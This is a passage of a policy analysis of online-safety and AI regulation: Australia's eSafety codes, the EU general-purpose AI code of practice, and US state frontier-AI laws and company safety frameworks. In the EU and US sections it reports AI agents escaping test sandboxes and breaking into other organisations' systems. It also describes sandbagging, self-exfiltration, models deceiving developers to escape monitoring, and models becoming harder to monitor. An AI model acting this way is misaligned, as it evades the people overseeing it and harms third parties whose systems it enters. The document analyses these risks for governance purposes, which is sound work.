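The second round of codes covered material that is mostly legal for adults but unsuitable for children. HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025) lists pornography, including deepfakes, and material on self-harm and simulated gambling. The Commissioner asked for these codes on 1 July 2024 and wanted them by 19 December. She then granted several extensions at industry's request, partly so the drafters could take account of new rules in other countries.

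In June 2025 the eSafety Commissioner agreed to register three codes, on search engines, hosting and internet providers. Everingham reports in *eSafety Commissioner to register three adult content codes* that she wanted further commitments on app stores, devices, social media and AI before registering the others. One of her concerns was AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner and can draw children into sexual conversations. She said in *eSafety registers three industry codes to protect children from pornography* that industry had just offered some of the changes she wanted, and that she would write standards if the result was not good enough. She registered the remaining six codes on 9 September.

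The codes require pornography sites to check that their visitors are adults. Search engines must check the ages of logged-in users and filter results for those who are probably children. Companies whose AI companions can produce sexual material or content that encourages self-harm must keep children from seeing it, either by checking ages or by preventing the companions from producing it.

| Rules | Request | In force | Months |
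|---|---|---|---|
| First five codes | April 2022 | December 2023 | 20 |
| First search engine code | April 2022 | March 2024 | 23 |
| Two replacement standards | April 2022 | December 2024 | 32 |
| Second round, first three codes | July 2024 | December 2025 | 18 |
| Second round, other six codes | July 2024 | March 2026 | 20 |

Each figure includes about six months between registration and the start date, which gave companies time to prepare. All the codes took much less time than European harmonised standards, although the standards contain far more technical detail.

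The rules on AI companions were still late. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services, opened to the public in September 2022, three and a half years before the codes applied to it. More than half of that time passed before the Commissioner asked for the second round of codes. Drafting and approval times exclude this first delay, before a regulator has noticed a problem and decided that it needs a code.

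### Enforcement and evidence of effect

The public can report a suspected breach, but eSafety doesn't settle individual disputes. When the last of the second-round codes took effect in March 2026, the eSafety Commissioner promised to act against "systemic non-compliance", which suggests isolated failures won't usually lead to penalties.

Some of the clearest results come from the standard on websites, which led two companies to change what they did. In September 2025 the Commissioner formally warned a British company whose "nudify" services had about 100,000 Australian visitors a month. People had used them to make fake nude images of schoolchildren. Within two months the company had withdrawn the services from Australia, although a determined user could probably find another nudify app. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, changed its terms after the Commissioner raised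 concerns. The new terms require people who upload models to reduce the risk of others using them to make child abuse material.

There is little independent evidence on the codes. Nobody seems to have tested them with trial notices, as civil society groups do for the EU's hate speech code. A government survey provides a baseline from before the second-round codes applied, when 26 per cent of children aged 10 to 15 had seen sexual images or videos online, and 19 per cent had seen them in the past year. If the survey is repeated, the past-year figure will be more useful, because a code cannot change what children saw before it existed. However, Australia also banned under-16s from having accounts on major social media platforms in December 2025, so it will be hard to separate the effects of the codes and the ban.

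In November 2026 the eSafety Commissioner called for regulators to have the technical skills and powers to examine platforms and AI systems independently, arguing that companies' policies and assurances cannot show whether safeguards work (Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*). A month earlier, The Queenslander's *Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards* (2026) reported that she was threatening technology companies with further penalties for doing too little to protect children.

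In August 2026 the eSafety Commissioner lost a court case about which rules apply to X. Both sides agreed that X came under the social media code, which industry had written, but the Commissioner argued that her own messaging standard also applied because X's users can message each other. Raper (2026), in *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner*, held that a service can belong to only one section of the industry. One reason, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court frees X Corp from second online safety standard* (2026), was that the Act favours industry codes and limits the Commissioner's power to write standards. The Commissioner had rejected industry's messaging code as too weak, but after this ruling the standard she wrote to replace it does not cover messages on social media platforms. The second round of codes does cover them, because industry wrote a separate code for those messages.

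### Objections to the procedure

Industry's first draft shapes the rest of the process, because the Commissioner can refuse a code but must then write a whole standard to replace it. That takes more than a year, so she has a reason to accept a mediocre code. Her record gives some reassurance, since she refused two of the first eight codes and in both rounds got changes by threatening to refuse more. Inman Grant's earlier career at Microsoft and Twitter does not seem to have made her lenient, though capture theorists often treat such a background as a warning sign.

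The public had about a month in 2022 to comment on eight draft codes. This was hard on small charities, which had to read all eight to find the weak points, while each industry association could concentrate on its own code. Later changes are even harder for outsiders to influence. The Commissioner was still negotiating with industry over chatbots in mid-2025, well after the main public consultation.

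Nottingham, an engineer who works on internet standards, objected in 2022 that the drafts heavily favoured big platforms at the expense of small businesses, community groups and individuals. The draft code on websites would have applied to almost every site, including those run by volunteers. This looks like the kind of capture that concerned Stigler, though the drafters may have been thinking only of the services they knew best.

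The Commissioner also has wide discretion, because people can reasonably disagree about which safeguards are "appropriate". One official decides how to balance child protection against privacy, and companies that need her approval may agree to measures Parliament never voted on. The X case shows that courts can limit which services her standards cover, but it did not test her judgement of what a good code contains.

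### A duty of care instead of codes

An independent review of the Act found that it had not kept pace with the internet. The government summarised the findings in the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), crediting codes and standards with "important protections" but calling the system for making them "burdensome and complicated". The review recommended a general duty of care, under which companies must prevent foreseeable harm without waiting for a rule on each kind of service. It also aimed to avoid giving platforms a safe harbour.

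Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care legislation on 25 November 2026. Companies must assess their risks in writing every year and reduce them, Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*. The House of Representatives added protection for children against chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

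The Department of Infrastructure's September draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), gives more detail on how this would work. A company would have to make its service safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", weighing the likely harm against the cost and the effect on privacy. It would also have to assess any change that could create new risks before making it. Under such a rule, Microsoft would have had to consider the dangers of the Bing chatbot before launch, and no code would have needed redrafting first.

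The disadvantage is that companies would know less about what they have to do. The draft lets the Commissioner publish guidelines and set binding requirements for risk assessments, which should help, but courts may take years to settle what counts as "reasonably practicable". Companies would also judge their own risks, as banks do with their capital models. The draft partly addresses this by letting the Commissioner and approved researchers test services with fake accounts, and by giving her the right to see any risk assessment within 30 days.

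The codes and standards remain in force, but the September draft would repeal them a year after royal assent, the formal approval that makes a bill law. If the final Act keeps that timetable, the rules on AI companions will lapse around the end of 2027, having been in force for only slightly longer than they took to produce.

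## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU finished its code of practice for general-purpose AI in about a year, whereas a harmonised standard takes six years on average. Thirteen outside experts wrote the text, though the companies the code covers had better access to them than anyone else. The Commission could not enforce the law behind the code until August 2026. That summer, two companies that had signed the code disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' computers.

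### What the AI Act asks of model providers

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task, and other companies build products on it. Article 53 of the AI Act requires the model's provider to document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

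According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025. The Commission could not demand information, inspect models or order recalls until a year later.

The Act does not specify how to evaluate a model or how much risk is too much. When legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, Parliament wanted specific legal duties. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to untested rules and proposed compulsory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Codes of practice then entered the Act during the final, private negotiations. Drafters could also finish a code before the duties began, which they could hardly have done with a harmonised standard.

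### Weaker than a presumption of conformity

Until a suitable harmonised standard exists, providers can rely on the code to "demonstrate compliance" with the AI Act, in the words of recital 117, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Under the code's objectives, however, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission can examine a provider that follows the code and still decide that it has not done enough. Only a harmonised standard confers a "presumption of conformity" under the Act. Some accounts overstate the code's legal effect. Henry Papadatos, for instance, writes in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that companies that follow the code gain this presumption.

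The code carries more weight than an ordinary industry document because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed it as adequate. The Commission has said it will mainly check whether signatories keep their commitments, and may take those commitments into account when setting fines. A provider that does not sign must show that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions.

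*Article 56 Codes of Practice* also lets the Commission write common rules itself if the AI Office, its unit for supervising general-purpose models, finds the code inadequate. The Commission could have done the same if the code had not been ready by August 2025. Since it has already found the code adequate, it would presumably have to reverse that judgement first. The original Act let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, which might have made the code the only accepted way to comply, but the article as amended in July 2026 no longer contains that paragraph.

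### A year of drafting

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office invites organisations to take part |
| 30 September 2024 | Nearly 1,000 people attend the first plenary |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, 36 pages |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, 66 pages |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline, which the drafters miss |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the AI Board publish their assessments |

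The code took a little over 11 months to draft and three weeks to approve. JTC 21 took more than three years to draft its only finished standard for high-risk systems.

The drafters were faster partly because they did not need consensus. The AI Office appointed thirteen unpaid experts, mostly computer scientists and AI governance researchers, to chair four working groups. The chairs read participants' comments but decided on the text themselves, so they could keep a rule most participants disliked. But they could not ignore everybody, because the code would have been useless if the main companies had refused to sign it or the Commission had rejected it.

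More than 1,000 applicants sought to take part, and the AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. Most of these organisations attended large online meetings, for which they submitted questions beforehand and voted on which ones the organisers should answer. They could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments.

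Model providers had separate workshops with the chairs, and American companies made up nearly half of those invited. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which campaigns for free expression, recalled the organisers telling the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

Holding separate workshops for providers was defensible, since only they can sign the code and they know the technology best. The Act also gives them a larger role: the AI Office may invite them to "participate" in the drafting, while other groups "may support the process". But this does not explain why, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, the organisers never circulated the workshop minutes as promised. The minutes would have allowed other participants to answer the companies' arguments.

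The investigation also criticised the consultants who helped the AI Office. The lead firm, Wavestone, was a Microsoft partner and won a Microsoft award while working on the code. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments for the drafters. A biased summary could have affected the text, but the investigation gives no example of one.

### From safety framework to incident report

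The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Nine of the thirteen experts wrote the third, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk and sets out ten commitments (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

The provider starts with a safety framework, in which it states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the framework, the provider must define risk tiers, describe the safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when its models will reach a higher tier. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy. The provider must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if something casts doubt on it, such as a serious incident involving another company's similar model.

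It then identifies the risks of the particular model. Four are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The provider must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and judge which of them are systemic. For each systemic risk, it writes scenarios describing how the harm could occur.

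Next, the provider estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, partly by testing the model. Testers must bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model detects a test and deliberately does badly. Independent outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is no more dangerous than one that already counts as safe, or the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty.

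The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose it has defined two tiers for cyberattacks. A model in the first tier helps a beginner use known methods, and a model in the second finds new flaws in well-protected systems by itself. Tests place a new model just below the second tier. The code requires a safety margin, because the tests may have missed some of the model's ability and the model may improve after release. The provider might therefore have to treat the model as second-tier, add the safeguards for that tier and assess it again. If the risk is still unacceptable, the provider has promised not to proceed.

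Safeguards can include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests and giving access only to vetted users. The code is more specific about theft, requiring providers to have security good enough to stop a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The security must also protect against insiders, including the AI model itself, which might copy itself out of the company's systems.

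Before releasing a model, the provider sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision. The report contains all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation so that officials can interpret the scores. A provider acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it submits an interim one. Providers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the models' capabilities and behaviour have not changed. The public gets only summaries, and only when they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

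The deadline for a first report of a serious incident depends on the harm and runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved. It is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

### What the text fixes and what it leaves open

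| Subject | Fixed in the text | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four compulsory risks; 14 capabilities to consider | Which other risks are systemic |
| Tests | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | The tests, which must be "at least state-of-the-art" |
| Acceptable risk | Measurable tiers and a safety margin | Where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable |
| Security | A minimum attacker and a list of measures | Other measures that achieve the same purpose |
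| Incidents | Deadlines for reports | How much detail to give |

The 14 listed capabilities include offensive hacking, long-term planning, evading human oversight, self-replication and automating AI research. The list is explicitly incomplete, so a provider cannot ignore a new danger just because the drafters, who worked before mid-2025, may have missed it. Some listed capabilities, such as using software tools and handling images, are no longer unusual in a model. The detailed security measures will probably become outdated first. One rule stays current without revision because it exempts providers from protecting any model less capable than one that anyone can download.

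For testing, the code mostly requires providers to follow the state of the art, which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as whatever providers accept as best. If every provider used poor tests for manipulation, those tests could therefore count as best practice, but a better method from a university could still be the state of the art. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which methods are at the forefront. A company that chooses its own method cannot be sure that the AI Office will agree, and an AI Office that lacks experts may have to accept the company's judgment.

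Officials can clarify the code without redrafting it. In October 2026, 15 months after the code came out, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report with a checklist on who inside a company should manage systemic risk. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. The taskforce is useful for routine questions, but if it began to decide how strict the commitments are, outsiders would have less say than in a public consultation.

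*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act is based on the assumption that a model's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is often untrue of agents that adapt and use new tools. The paper finds that the Act contains little on people misusing agents, whereas the code requires extensive precautions. In that respect the code is more current than the Act. The paper also warns that giving providers so much discretion could dilute the rules.

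The code lets the company that wants to release the model make the most important decision, which is how much risk is acceptable. Banks that calculate their own capital requirements have a similar conflict of interest. Papadatos would like regulators to set explicit limits eventually, as American aviation authorities do when they allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. He accepts that this is difficult for AI because AI risk management is so new.

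### Weakened drafts and stronger practice

Meta told officials in a confidential paper that the second draft was "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on whether it would sign. Because the code was voluntary, such threats gave the companies leverage they would not have had over a binding rule.

The clearest change was that the third draft made it optional for providers to assess the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination", which the second draft had listed as a systemic risk that every provider had to assess. Google and Microsoft had asked for this change in identical wording, according to lobby papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The third draft also softened the copyright rules. Instead of having to check the copyright status of datasets they got from others, providers would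 only have to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about it.

The investigation came out before the final text, which did not restore discrimination to the compulsory list but made it one of the examples that providers must draw on when they look for other risks. A provider must therefore consider whether its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination, but can conclude that it does not.

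This is better evidence of industry influence than there is for the password clause in EN 18031, because the companies' request and the change are both on record. It also meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, since the Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights. The evidence is weaker on whether the request caused the change. The same definition covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate too. The drafters may have moved discrimination for that reason, or because of pressure from the American government, which had also complained about the code. They cannot easily settle the matter, because they signed declarations that forbid them to disclose details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's permission.

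Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, compares the final text with companies' existing practices and reaches a much more favourable conclusion. No company's framework fully covered the four risks that the code requires companies to address. Anthropic's did not cover manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. Most companies tested what a model could do without estimating how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. Several had published no framework. The code also requires outside evaluators, whereas companies had mostly assessed their own models.

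Both accounts can be true, because lobbying can weaken a draft that still improves on existing practice. If industry did cause the changes, they would be what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, since the public is still better off with the code than without it. This assumes that companies do what they promised, which cannot be confirmed from the code's text alone.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms, such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias, for which the safety chapter may never matter. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

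Meta refused to sign the code, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed it either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta had objected to the drafts and did not sign even though some of them were weakened. The law applies to all four companies if they offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, but the AI Office has to assess their methods without a common text to compare them with.

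Companies must accept or reject each chapter of this code as a whole, whereas the disinformation code let platforms drop individual measures. A signatory that dislikes outside testing, for example, cannot omit it and keep the rest of the safety chapter. This should prevent the kind of gradual retreat that occurred when the disinformation code gained legal effect, though a company could still withdraw altogether.

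### Agents that left their test environments

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, says the AI Office was very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

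By then it had a serious case to examine. According to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed over the summer that models had escaped from a test environment onto the public internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The companies had been testing how well the models could attack and defend computers. The affected organisations were the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and three other firms.

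The code already covered much of this. Providers must assess the risks of both loss of control and cyberattacks. They must also isolate their models in "sandboxes", closed environments that a program should not be able to leave, although the stated purpose is to stop a model copying itself. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it. The incidents therefore raise the question of whether the companies followed the code, rather than showing that it was out of date. Investigators could answer that question by examining how the companies built the test environments and when they reported each break-in.

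The AI Office approached OpenAI and Anthropic in October. In November the Commission asked them for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December it was still assessing the replies, and Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

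The Act may not cover what happened. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. The code applies to a model's whole life, including development before release, but it cannot extend the law. If those lawyers are right, a signatory that failed to isolate a model during testing might have broken its promise without becoming liable to a fine from the Commission. Papadatos (2025) pointed out a similar gap for models that a company uses only internally. The attack on Hugging Face also took place a few days before the Commission's powers began, which may give OpenAI another argument.

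### Too few people to check

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030. AI Founders, a Czech site, expects the AI Office to act mostly on complaints until it grows. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

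Three months between gaining new powers and sending detailed follow-up questions is not especially slow for a regulator. The more serious problem is that most of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from its provider. In an open letter in November, three research and advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell, argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for instance by checking test results and how much computing power a company used.

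The AI Office can check a company's tests by asking for more samples from them, comparing the results with those of outside evaluators and demanding access to the model itself. Access is the most valuable, but officials need time, computing power and rare skills to use it. The code recommends at least 20 working days for most evaluations. A team of 36 could not evaluate every new frontier model for all four compulsory risks at that pace, so it will have to choose the models and risks that matter most.

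### When the code will change

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review of codes "as appropriate", particularly as standards emerge, without setting a date. The third draft of the safety chapter recommended regular reviews, but the final version has no timetable for revision. The AI Office is expected to review the code at least every two years, so the first review would be due by the summer of 2027.

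If a new version did take effect every two years, and approval again took three weeks, the text in force would be about 13 months old on average and 25 months old at most. It would be far more current than harmonised standards, though new models would still come out faster than new versions of the code. But a review does not have to lead to a new version. The European Commission's page on the code mentions no revision, so the text of July 2025, now 17 months old, still appears to be the only one. At the speed of the first round, drafters would have had to start in August 2026 to have a complete replacement approved by August 2027. A narrower revision, such as one on how to isolate agents during tests, could still be ready by then.

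## Company safety frameworks and voluntary commitments in the United States

AI companies invented safety frameworks as voluntary policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers still decide what their frameworks contain.

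### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must describe how they approach ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside assessments, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The first subject is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". No official has to approve the best practices, so the leading companies can largely set them by agreeing with each other. A company also only has to describe its approach to them, so it could probably comply while adopting few.

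California's SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company can change its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is hurt. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026 would probably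 not qualify unless the models had deceived the companies in this way. The EU code requires a report on any serious cybersecurity breach.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 list the same ten subjects.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework compulsory from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
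| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| How officials can update the rules | Yearly advice to the legislature | A state office can write rules | Yearly advice to the legislature |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to describe their approach "in detail". It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and requires the large developers to fund the office. Penalties reach $3 million for repeat violations.

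Illinois was the first state to require audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the version that passed the state Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as websites paid for their privacy seals. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the company has a framework and follows it, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

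Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers release the same models everywhere. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this outcome, which it calls "reverse federalism".

### What the legislators left out

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must take account of technical developments, research and international standards, but the definitions change only if the legislature passes an amendment.

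Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the California law "lacks updateability". The group would give a federal agency the power to set formal standards, partly by adopting the best of companies' existing practices. Updating matters most for the computing threshold, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state might then need more legislation.

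An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update one of the bill's definitions and required yearly independent audits from 2030, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. A California State Assembly committee had chosen 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped both provisions. Illinois has since decided to require audits from 2028.

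New York's law lost more of its provisions. The bill passed by the legislature in 2025 barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) records her objection that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amended law has no such ban. It also has lower fines and omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

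In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. That is some evidence of what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, but Hochul's objection was also reasonable. There is no agreed measure of "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, and a company that must meet three different state laws spends money on lawyers that it could spend on testing.

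New York's law is the easiest of the three to keep current because the state's new office can require companies to report or publish additional information without going back to the legislature. But the Act's wording on additional requirements covers only information, so the office probably could not order a company to use stronger safeguards.

### How the companies have changed their frameworks

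Companies update their frameworks far more often than regulators update codes. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, or about one every four months. Each of the last two revisions of the FX Global Code came more than three years after the previous version.

| Framework | Date | Main changes | Tighter or looser |
|---|---|---|---|
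| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer interval between tests; clearer capability thresholds | Mixed |
| Anthropic 2.1 | March 2025 | More thresholds for weapons and AI research | Tighter |
| Anthropic 2.2 | May 2025 | Security measures need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | No commitment to pause; new risk reports and outside reviews | Looser on action, tighter on disclosure |
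| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research, among others | Mixed |
| OpenAI, second version | April 2025 | Persuasion no longer a tracked risk; safeguards can depend on rivals | Mostly looser |
| Google DeepMind, second version | February 2025 | Recommended security levels; adoption can depend on rivals | Mixed |
| Google DeepMind, third version | September 2025 | Harmful manipulation added; more checks on internal use | Tighter |

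Companies loosened some terms for practical reasons. In 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed, poor-quality testing. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework because it planned to handle the risk through its usage policies and its rules for how models behave. That may work, but neither prevents the release of a model that is too persuasive, as the first version of the framework could have.

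Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy defined safety levels, each with its own precautions. It required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with those precautions (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0 removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet.

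Anthropic's explanation is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". In a statement to which Firstpost referred, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

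Anthropic's policy now lists what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that would hold up even against well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses against simpler weapons, applied to more kinds of request. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

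The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent". People also argued about whether Anthropic had broken a promise. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled that Anthropic's employees had said the company might revise the old policy, but had never described it as conditional on what other companies did.

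Anthropic's policy does contain some commitments. The company must now publish reports on the overall risk from its models and explain why the benefits justify it, and the policy provides for outside experts to review some of these reports. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic assessed this itself, but the goal was specific enough for an outsider to check.

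The thresholds have also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. A model now reaches the threshold for AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. In 2025 Anthropic also had a lower threshold, for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add lower thresholds again.

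### Fast updates without a floor

By early 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all made some of their safeguards depend on what their competitors did. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, say so publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic tied some of its safeguards to competitors' behavior ten months after OpenAI did.

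The frameworks are therefore very current, but frequent revision has not kept their protections as strong. The companies added new risks as they learned about them, but they also withdrew their most burdensome promises. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, and nothing in the law would have prevented this. Companies must explain such changes to California, but the state has no power to reject them.

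The legal link is weaker still, because a company does not have to use its voluntary policy as its legal framework. Anthropic notes that its policy "may serve some regulatory requirements" and that separate compliance documents address SB 53's definitions. Keeping them separate makes some sense, because the statute measures harm in deaths and dollars, while Anthropic uses a broader idea of catastrophe. But it also lets a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the Attorney General can enforce. The main legal check on the voluntary policy is then the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

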